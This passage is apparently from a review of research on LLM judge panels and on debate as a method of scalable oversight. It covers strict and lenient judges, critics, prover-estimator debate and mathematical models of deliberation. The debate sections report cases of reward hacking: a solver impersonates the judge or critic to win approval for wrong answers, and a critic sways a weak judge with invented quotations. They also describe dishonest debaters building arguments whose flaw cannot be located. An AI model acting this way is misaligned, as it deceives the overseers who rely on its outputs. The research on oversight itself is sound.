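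They tested it on 11,100 human-labelled replies from 11 models or model configurations. The replies answered a dozen kinds of request, from plain harmful questions to elaborate attacks over several turns. With the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, the system reached a kappa of 0.733. GPT-4o, judging alone, reached 0.759 at about twice the cost. JailJudge, an earlier multi-model design, reached 0.555 with the same Qwen model, so the way the judges work together matters.

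The argument between critic and defender accounts for a large part of the result:

| Rounds of argument | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa with human labels | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first round. But Lin and colleagues did not test two neutral judges in place of the critic and the defender, so the table shows that an exchange before the verdict helps, but not that the roles need to be opposed. GPT-4o also judged without the screening and the other preparatory steps, and its lead might have been larger with them.

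### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Song and colleagues ran the missing comparison on a different task. They had six models grade their 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. The models were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

In the main condition, one copy of a model acts as a strict judge and another as a lenient one. The strict judge must assume that an essay has flaws and give no more than 3 for anything without specific evidence. The lenient judge must look for potential, give at least 3 unless it finds an obvious flaw, and consider a 4 despite some weaknesses. They first score separately. Then, in four further rounds, each judge reads the other's previous scores and reasons and may revise its own. The verdict is the average of their final scores.

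The researchers compared this panel with a single neutral judge, with each role alone, with two neutral judges in discussion, and with a strict and a lenient judge who could read each other's reasons but no numbers. The table gives averages over the six models. A lower RMSE and a higher rank correlation mean closer agreement with the human raters.

| Procedure | Essays: RMSE | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: rank correlation |
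|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| The same, with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

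The strict and lenient pair did worse than one neutral judge on every measure. Its error on essays was 45% higher, and most of that increase disappeared when both judges had the same neutral role.

#### Why the two stances did not cancel out

After a strict and a lenient judge discussed their scores, the pair's average was closer to the strict judge's average than to the lenient judge's. On the essays, the strict judge alone averaged 2.73 and the lenient judge alone 3.57, while the human average was 3.49. After discussion, the pair averaged 2.90, below the midpoint of 3.15 and about four-fifths of the way from the lenient judge's average to the strict judge's. On the summaries, the pair averaged 3.83, compared with a midpoint of 3.95.

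Before any discussion, the strict prompt put essay marks 0.75 points below the human average, while the lenient prompt put them only 0.09 above it. That imbalance alone would put the midpoint below the human average, and the discussion lowered the marks further. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the pair's average essay mark fell from 3.08 before the judges read each other's views to 2.45 at the end.

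Song and colleagues blame the roles more than the discussion, because two neutral judges in discussion averaged 3.25, close to the single judge's 3.35. Judging by their figures, though, the harm seems to have come from combining the roles with discussion. Without discussion, averaging the strict and lenient judges' essay marks would have put the result about 0.19 points below the single judge's average. Discussion lowered it by another 0.25 points.

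The wording of the later prompts may explain why the lenient judge gave way. On essays, the lenient judge must lower any mark it gave without evidence, while the strict judge may raise a mark that was too harsh but must not credit any strength it cannot verify in the text. The instructions for summaries are more balanced, because one judge must raise marks where it was too harsh and the other must lower them where it was too generous. The pair also fell 0.12 points below the midpoint on summaries, compared with 0.25 on essays. This is only suggestive, since the tasks differ in other ways. It may also be easier to point to a flaw than to show that an essay has none, which would favour the strict judge even if the prompts were balanced.

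#### What hiding the scores did

When the judges could not see each other's scores, the error on essays rose from 0.935 to 1.040, and the average gap between their final marks grew from 0.18 to 0.39 points. Song and colleagues conclude that the scores help the judges to coordinate. They had also considered anchoring, in which one judge's score pulls the other's marks towards it, but if that were the main cause, hiding the scores should have helped.

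However, their test removed more than the scores, because the program replaced every number in the written reasons with a placeholder. A judge that detected a wrong date or death toll in a summary could no longer give the other judge the correct figure. Some of the harm may come from this loss of evidence, particularly on summaries.

#### Differences between models

The averages hide a sharp division between the six models. These are their errors on the essays:

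| Model | Single judge | Two neutral judges | Strict and lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.599 | 0.635 | 0.600 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.643 | 1.035 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.640 | 0.814 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.938 | 0.864 | 1.281 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.518 | 0.537 | 1.207 |

The smallest and largest Gemma models were no less accurate with the strict and lenient roles, but GPT-4o-mini's error more than doubled. Size does not explain the pattern, since the two 27-billion-parameter models behaved quite differently. Agreement between the judges does not explain it either. The two Gemma 27B judges moved closer together and settled near the human average. The two Qwen 9B judges started a full point apart and almost agreed after one exchange, but their marks were far too low. The small Gemma judges stayed about 0.6 points apart throughout, yet the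 average of their marks remained accurate.

Neutral roles sometimes hurt performance too. Gemma 12B did worse with two neutral judges than with a strict and a lenient one, and its results account for most of the average gap between a single judge and two neutral judges.

Mixing models did not remove the problem. The error on essays was 1.143 when Qwen 9B was strict and Gemma 27B lenient, and 0.746 when the roles were swapped. Both were well above the 0.528 for Gemma 27B alone.

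#### How far the human marks decide the result

The lenient judge on its own had the lowest error of all, but this doesn't show that lenient judges are better in general. The human raters in both datasets were fairly generous, averaging 3.49 and 4.29 out of 5, so a lenient judge starts closer to their scores. If the human raters had been harsh, the strict judge might have had a lower error.

But generous human marks cannot explain the pair's poor rank correlation, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The strict role alone ranked essays almost as well as the neutral judge, with a correlation of 0.499 against 0.504. After discussion, the correlation was 0.424, lower than for either role alone, so the judges' revisions had made them worse at telling good essays from bad ones. Most of the decline came from GPT-4o-mini and the two smaller Gemma models, while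 the rankings from both Qwen models barely changed.

### A critic that must find fault

Another common role is the critic, meant to stop a judge from settling too quickly on its first impression. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested how a critic affects a judge's consistency. A judge scores two answers from 1 to 10. A critic then reads the evaluation, looks for weaknesses and gaps, and gives its own scores. Its instructions encourage it to differ from the judge. The judge then keeps or revises its scores. After three such exchanges, the answer with the judge's higher final score wins.

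The researchers ran the whole procedure twice on each pair of answers, once with their order reversed, and counted how often the same answer won. The judge in this table is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Judging 480 pairs from MT-Bench alone, it was consistent 77.2% of the time.

| Critic | Consistency after one exchange | After three exchanges |
|---|---|---|
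| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| The same Qwen model | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.4% | 61.7% |

Ma and colleagues also changed the prompts by lengthening one answer, stating that most people preferred one of the answers, or asking the models to reason step by step before judging. Across all the changes and pairings, consistency fell by about 8 percentage points after the first exchange and did not recover.

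A design with a final judge resisted much better. Up to four models evaluate the answers separately, and the final judge either picks the best evaluation or writes its own after reading them all. No model is instructed to disagree. Across all tests, the final judge's consistency was only 1.4 points below a single judge's, and there was no clear difference when the answers were swapped. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading four evaluations, its consistency under swapped order rose from 79.3% to 81.9% on MT-Bench, and to 85.4% on a second dataset.

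#### Bias or added randomness

Ma and colleagues interpret the fall in consistency as an amplification of bias. A judge with a strong preference for the first answer would change its verdict when the answers swap places, but so would a judge whose verdicts had merely become less stable. If a judge with no position bias gives the wrong one of two verdicts at random in 10% of runs, two runs will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If a critic's objections raise the random errors to 20%, the runs will agree only 68% of the time. This drop occurs without any position bias and is similar in size to the worst in the table.

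Telling the two apart would require running the critic twice on the same prompt with nothing changed, as Lukassen and colleagues did for single judges. Ma and colleagues don't report doing this. They set the models to almost no randomness, but a small change in the judge's first evaluation can still change the critic's objection and the judge's revision. Equal scores count as a tie, so a one-point shift can change the verdict.

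Their own results are consistent with both explanations. Consistency fell under all four changes to the prompt, most of all when the models had to reason first, a request that favours neither answer. That looks more like general instability than a stronger bias. But in another test, they altered a critic's internal workings so that the order of the answers could not affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency as a judge was 81.7% after one exchange and 83.1% after three. Its consistency was 79.3% when it judged alone and 66.7% after one exchange with an ordinary copy of itself as critic. Some of the harm therefore probably came from critics that were sensitive to order. However, the altered critic was also a much older model and may have been less able to change the judge's verdict.

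Whatever the cause, a verdict that depends on the order of the answers is a problem for the evaluator. But Ma and colleagues did not compare the final verdicts with human preferences, so their study does not show whether the critic made verdicts less accurate. A judge that changes its mind more often may also correct more of its mistakes.

### Whether varied roles are essential

The claim that a panel needs varied roles is often based on ChatEval's small test with identical personas. D3 and RADAR seem to support it, with gains of 3.8 and 4.8 points. The strict and lenient judges are a clear counterexample, since they did worse than two neutral judges in both tasks. The studies differ in several ways that could explain why their results conflict.

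In ChatEval's main test and D3, judges choose the better of two answers. A harsh judge is likely to be harsh on both, so much of the harshness cancels out. When a judge marks a single essay, its harshness directly lowers the mark. Personas could therefore help with comparisons even if they would distort marks. Safety verdicts are also vulnerable, because an overly suspicious panel will condemn harmless replies. RADAR's role comparison gives only a single accuracy figure, which does not show how often that happened.

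The kind of task may also affect how much roles help, but the evidence is mixed. Harrasse and colleagues found that personas raised D3's accuracy by 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, and by 0.5 points on coding, maths and factual questions. These figures are hard to rely on, because D3's accuracy with personas was below 81% on both kinds of task, which cannot average out to the 85.1% reported overall. There is also reason to expect roles to help most where there are facts to discover. In the safety example, the auditor could find the euphemism once another judge had pointed it out. Whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4 is often a matter of standards, and a lenient judge that adopts a stricter standard has not necessarily learned anything about the essay.

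The procedures also differ in who decides. D3's advocates and the small-model panel's critic and defender argue, but other judges give the verdict. Song and colleagues instead averaged the two partisan judges' marks. D3's consistency under swapped order rose from 81.7% with one juror to 94.8% with five jurors given personas, whereas Ma and colleagues found that consistency fell when a single judge had to answer a critic. A single judge's bad revision isn't offset by other votes, as an unstable judgement can be on a panel of five.

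None of the studies used judges as strong as the leading models of late 2026, and none compared different kinds of role on the same task. The case for roles that divide up the checking is stronger than for roles that prescribe a harsh or generous verdict. But even RADAR's comparison changes the prompts and how the verdict is reached along with the roles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the roles. An evaluator can at least test each role alone on a sample with human marks before the judges confer. On the Korean essays, that test would have shown that the strict judge scored three-quarters of a point too low and that the lenient judge was too close to the human average to offset it.

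## Debate between opposing models in front of a judge

In a debate, unlike in a deliberation, two models argue and a separate judge gives the verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided.

The two debaters read the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched and lets the model train against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did.

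In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice would lose if she switched her answer from Alaska to Hawaii. The debate ends when neither side has a reply that could change the judge's mind. The exchange follows a single line of argument to a point small enough for the judge to settle, instead of covering all the merits of both places.

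### Why honesty might win

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognise. If the claim holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues leave the claim to be tested by experiments, because whether it holds depends on the judge. A human judge who already believes a false statement, for example, may reject every argument against it.

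"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory that a computer needs to solve them. The judge in the analogy is a program limited to polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model gives the judge a solution to check, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Each further objection or reply lets it settle harder questions. With enough turns and perfect play by the debaters, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

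Counting the prime numbers below a trillion shows how this works. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it the same way, and after about 40 steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

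The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. Their one formal experiment used a small program that recognises handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

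### What debaters gain by winning

Deliberating judges are prompted to be accurate, or sometimes to agree, which gives them little reason to press an objection that the others dismiss. A debater can win by pressing such an objection, so debate should expose errors that agreeable judges would let pass. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but the debaters could then collude on false statements that sound consistent.

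But debate hides what the debaters would have answered on their own. The original rules let both debaters choose the same answer, but many later experiments, including those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), assign them opposing answers, so one has to defend a wrong answer. In deliberation, a judge's first-round judgement is at least an attempt at the right answer, and an evaluator can count it as a vote. Neither design reliably exposes an error that all the models share, since two copies of a model with the same false belief may never dispute it.

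A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to attack even good work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both sides of a debate about maths problems. One copy wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

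Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. With limits of up to 150 words, the debate worked much better. When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to win approval for wrong answers (reward hacking). Before training was two-thirds complete, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a real critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers.

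### The experiments of 2024

Most earlier experiments did not train the debaters. They tested whether reading a debate helps a weaker judge to find the right answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the judge weaker by hiding information. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers and three rounds of argument, in which a program marked the quotations that came from the text. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model.

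| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate made up for much, but not all, of what a judge loses by not reading it.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 arguments and submitting the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made it less accurate. Verified quotations were probably also essential to the gain in accuracy, because without them a debater could invent a story that fits the wrong answer.

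True claims have only a weak advantage when a model argues without an opponent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with people who were unsure of the answer, models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident in the truth.

In the story experiment, debate may have helped mainly by passing hidden information to the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore used nine tasks, six of which hid nothing from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

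Debate compared less favourably with having the judge answer the question alone. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except Gemma, though less than letting the judge read the text. On written questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as maths and logic, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. Gemma's results fit a 2019 argument, recounted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

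Debate looked better in cases where a model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges accepted a lone consultant's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

Results are still mixed with newer debaters. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. With two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above guessing. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that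 could be due to chance. Both models started far above the human judges, so they had less room to improve.

### Lies that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting example, Bob can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong, but real debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument with a flaw that nobody can find. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution.

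One example of the problem uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and, for each range, claims that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but the rules require him to identify a false one, and he can't. If he picks a range at random, Alice's claim about it is probably true, and she wins.

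In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. She gains only if she gets the direction right, and her gain is proportional to Bob's error. A human judges the final, smallest claim.

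Suppose Alice makes 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Bob can maintain that her overall claim is false without knowing where the flaw is.

This also lets Bob defeat some true arguments by casting a little doubt on each of many steps. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in the individual claims. For example, it can cover a review in which two-thirds of the studies favour a drug, but not a long mathematical proof that fails if one step is false. If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true. The first version of the main theorem defined stability wrongly,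 which a July 2026 version corrects.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of her claims to examine.

Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at random, and checking ten different papers would expose her about 96% of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim could be enough to create the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Alice loses in this second case because her margin is so thin.

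With this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does, while the earlier guarantee held only on average. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about human judgement. Both papers offer proofs and no experiments, and both assume the human answers the smallest questions correctly.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

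Real judges may fail to check even a small claim. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles to study when a weak judge makes good use of a critic. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A copy of that model, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and argued for that view. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem and the solution, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

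In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time, because the proposer chose the answer it defended. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. For the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the table's last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

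| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
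| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so part of that gain came from the prompt's wording. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct ones about as often as before. This drop matters in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work.

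Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Solving more problems than the judge is not enough, because every strong model in the study did so. But gpt-oss-120B was slightly worse at recognising correct solutions than its judge was without any arguments, and Qwen3.5-35B was only 0.7 points better than its judge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study cannot show which matters more. With only five pairings, the general capability of the models could also explain the split.

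A companion essay by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's code rejected a number only if it was below n. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2n − 1. With three nodes the minimum is 5, but the code accepted 3. The judge, which had approved the code without a critic, now derived the bound, traced the example and rejected the code.

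In the failure, the critic correctly objected that the code gave a wrong result for an input of 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, incorrectly wrote in a table that the code handled 0 as a special case, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and their scores did not measurably change. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. Rebuttals may still be useful in training. In the 2026 maths experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, and the critic learned to sway it with invented quotations. When the solver was allowed to reply, the solver's accuracy returned almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge.

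In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's. An evaluator who trusts the critic could therefore use its verdict directly and save the cost of the judge. The weak judge is useful when the evaluator can't trust the stronger model, which is the situation debate was designed for.

### What carries over to panels of judges

Members of a deliberating panel both argue and decide, but they too can benefit when one member raises an objection that the others can check. Most of that benefit may come early, as it did in the safety evaluations by Lin and colleagues.

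The two conditions also suggest a test to run before judges confer. An evaluator can use a sample with a human reference to measure whether a prospective critic is more accurate than the judges it will address, then read some transcripts to see whether those judges check the critic's claims. In a panel of equally good judges, no judge has this overall advantage in accuracy, although one may have noticed something on a particular item. The critic should also be free to agree, because an objection is weak evidence about the quality of the work if the critic must always object.

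The theoretical guarantees for debate do not carry over to panels of judges. They depend on opposing rewards and a question that splits into parts small enough to settle, but judges in a panel usually receive no reward, and an essay mark often doesn't split this way. An evaluator also should not count an assigned advocate's position as a vote, since the same model would have argued the other side under a different prompt. D3, which gives models courtroom roles, avoids this problem by leaving the verdict to jurors.

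Using several judges for a debate does not reliably help either. Carro and colleagues also had groups of three to seven judges read a debate and then vote or deliberate. A weighted vote raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method significantly improved groups of language models, even with more judges. When similar models deliberated, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, even when the judges who started out correct had been more confident. In mixed groups, the pattern reversed.

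## Two mathematical models of how judgements change between rounds

In 2025, two teams tried to prove how deliberation affects accuracy and reached opposite conclusions. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) showed that reading other judges' answers leaves a judge's belief in the right answer unchanged on average. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) offered a proof that deliberation beats a majority vote. The models differ mainly in how a judge uses another judge's message. In the first, the judge counts it as a vote in a tally, while in the second, the judge treats it as evidence about how to interpret the item. Both models assume that every item has one right answer.

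### Beliefs as counts

Choi and colleagues represent a judge's beliefs by a count for each possible answer. A judge with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 60%. The higher the total count, the more firmly the judge holds this belief. Counts of 30 and 20 also give 60%, but five votes for the right answer would raise that probability only to 64%, compared with 80% for counts of 3 and 2.

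The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. To answer, the judge draws one such set, then draws an answer using those probabilities. The first draw represents the judge's uncertainty, and the second represents the randomness with which a language model generates text. Over both draws, the probability of any answer is its count divided by the total of all the counts.

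After each round, the judge reads the whole panel's latest answers, including its own. It adds 1 to an answer's count for each judge that gave that answer. The rationales do not affect the counts.

Take five judges that all start with counts of 3 and 2. On average, three of their five votes are right, so the counts become 6 and 4 and the belief stays at 60%. In any particular discussion the belief can move a long way:

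| Right votes in the first round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.0% | 7.7% | 23.0% | 34.6% | 25.9% | 7.8% |
| Belief in the right answer afterwards | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

If we weight each belief in the bottom row by its probability, the average is exactly 60%. The same holds for any starting counts. Let p be the judge's belief in the right answer, S its total count and n the number of answers it reads. Its count for the right answer is then pS. If the judges it reads hold the same belief on average, it can expect np right answers, and

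expected new belief = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Its expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It rises and falls, but nobody can predict a gain from past results.

The proof requires a judge's belief to equal the average belief of the judges it reads. This is true when identical judges all read one another and when a judge rereads only its own answers, so in this model revising alone is no more useful than deliberating.

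Individual beliefs can drift in a mixed panel. Suppose one judge has counts of 8 and 2 and another has 4 and 6. After they read each other's answers, the stronger judge's expected belief falls from 80% to about 77%, and the weaker judge's rises from 40% to 43%. Their average stays at 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that this pooled belief is a martingale if all judges read one another's answers and have equal total counts.

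### What this means for the verdict

Before any discussion, a majority of the five judges is right 68% of the time, although each judge is right only 60% of the time. Choi and colleagues conclude that "majority vote does essentially all the work". They also prove that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, provided the judges vote independently and the right answer is more likely than any other single answer. For N judges, K possible answers and a lead of Δ over the next most likely answer,

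probability of a right majority ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), if N > K/Δ²

The bound is loose. In the example, K is 2 and Δ is 0.2, so the bound applies only to panels of more than 50 judges. A direct calculation for 101 such judges gives about 98%.

The verdict can become less accurate even if the judges' average belief stays constant. If the five judges read one another's first votes and then vote again, the second majority is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less often than the first. The judges' errors have become linked, because an unlucky first round misleads all of them.

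The loss is greater if discussion ends in unanimity, as it often does. Hu and colleagues found that by the second round of discussion, panels of seven copies of a model tended to be either all correct or all wrong. If the average belief stayed at 60% and all five judges always ended in agreement, the panel would be right 60% of the time, no better than a single judge.

On items that mislead the judges, discussion instead makes the majority slightly more accurate. With counts of 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, the first majority is right 31.7% of the time and the second 33.3%. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency, and discussion in this model slightly weakens that amplification.

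### How well the counts describe real judges

Choi and colleagues tested their theory by tracking the average accuracy of five copies of a model over five rounds. They call the results essentially flat, and many of them are. On 272 medical questions, the Qwen2.5-7B copies' accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of 80.2%. But on 126 formal logic questions, it fell steadily from 49.4% to 40.5%, a drop that a martingale doesn't predict. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first and second rounds.

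Even a flat average would be weak evidence of a martingale, which has to hold on each item. If judges adopt the majority's view, for example, their accuracy could rise from 60% to 100% on half the items and fall from 40% to 0% on the other half. The average would stay at 50%, even though the direction of change on every item was predictable. Choi and colleagues also ran the same round five times to estimate the expected next value directly. They found differences of at most 2.3 points, but those figures are averages over questions too.

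The model also leaves out much of what the judges in earlier sections did. A judge adds one vote whether it reads a correct calculation or a bare guess. The model doesn't suit marks on a scale either. If one judge gives an essay 2 and another gives it 4, both may settle on 3, but in the model the count for 3 cannot grow when nobody has voted for it. Choi and colleagues suggest letting a vote for one answer count partly towards similar answers, which might fix this.

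If a judge knows that the others are copies with the same beliefs, it learns nothing new about the item from their votes and, if rational, would ignore them. A judge that follows the counting rule instead treats the repeated votes as new evidence. Real judges may do this, but the result still applies to judges that gain nothing from one another's reasons, so it does not show that reasons are useless.

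### Messages as evidence about the item

Hu and colleagues start from how a judge interprets an item. They call an interpretation a latent concept, because the judge has to infer it from the text. A judge spreads its belief over the possible concepts, then answers according to them. When it reads the panel's responses, it updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a concept ∝ initial belief × fit with the item × fit with response 1 × … × fit with response n

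The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the fit is the probability of seeing that item or response if the concept is the true one.

In the safety evaluation described earlier, the reply to the request for "magic water" could be about either a drug or folklore. Suppose a judge reads the item and gives the drug interpretation a 30% chance. It would call the reply unsafe 90% of the time if it adopted the drug interpretation and 20% of the time if it adopted the folklore one. The correct verdict is unsafe, so the judge's overall chance of being right is 41%.

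Another judge then points out that "magic water" is a euphemism for a drug. If that response is four times as likely when the drug interpretation is correct, the odds of that interpretation go from 3:7 to 12:7. The first judge now gives it a 63% chance, and the judge's chance of calling the reply unsafe rises to 64%. A good reason can therefore have far more influence than one vote.

Hu and colleagues call a response strongly consistent if it fits the true concept better than any other. Their first theorem compares two sets of responses, one with at least one strongly consistent response and one with none. They conclude that judges who read the first set are more likely to be right in the next round. Their second theorem concludes that the vote after deliberation is more accurate than the majority vote before it. The two theorems rest on six assumptions:

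| Assumption | How it can fail for real judges |
|---|---|
| A judge's answer depends on the other responses only through the concept it infers. | A judge moves its score towards a number it has read without changing its interpretation. |
| The true concept leads to the right answer more often than any other. | An essay has no single true interpretation, and human raters read it differently. |
| The item fits the true concept better than any other. | The item is misleading, like a dangerous request written as folklore. |
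| No judge rules out a concept completely. | A judge has never met a euphemism and cannot consider it. |
| Given the concept, the judges' responses are independent. | The judges share a blind spot, or have already read the same messages. |
| At least one first response is strongly consistent with the true concept. | Every judge misses the point, or one is right only by luck. |

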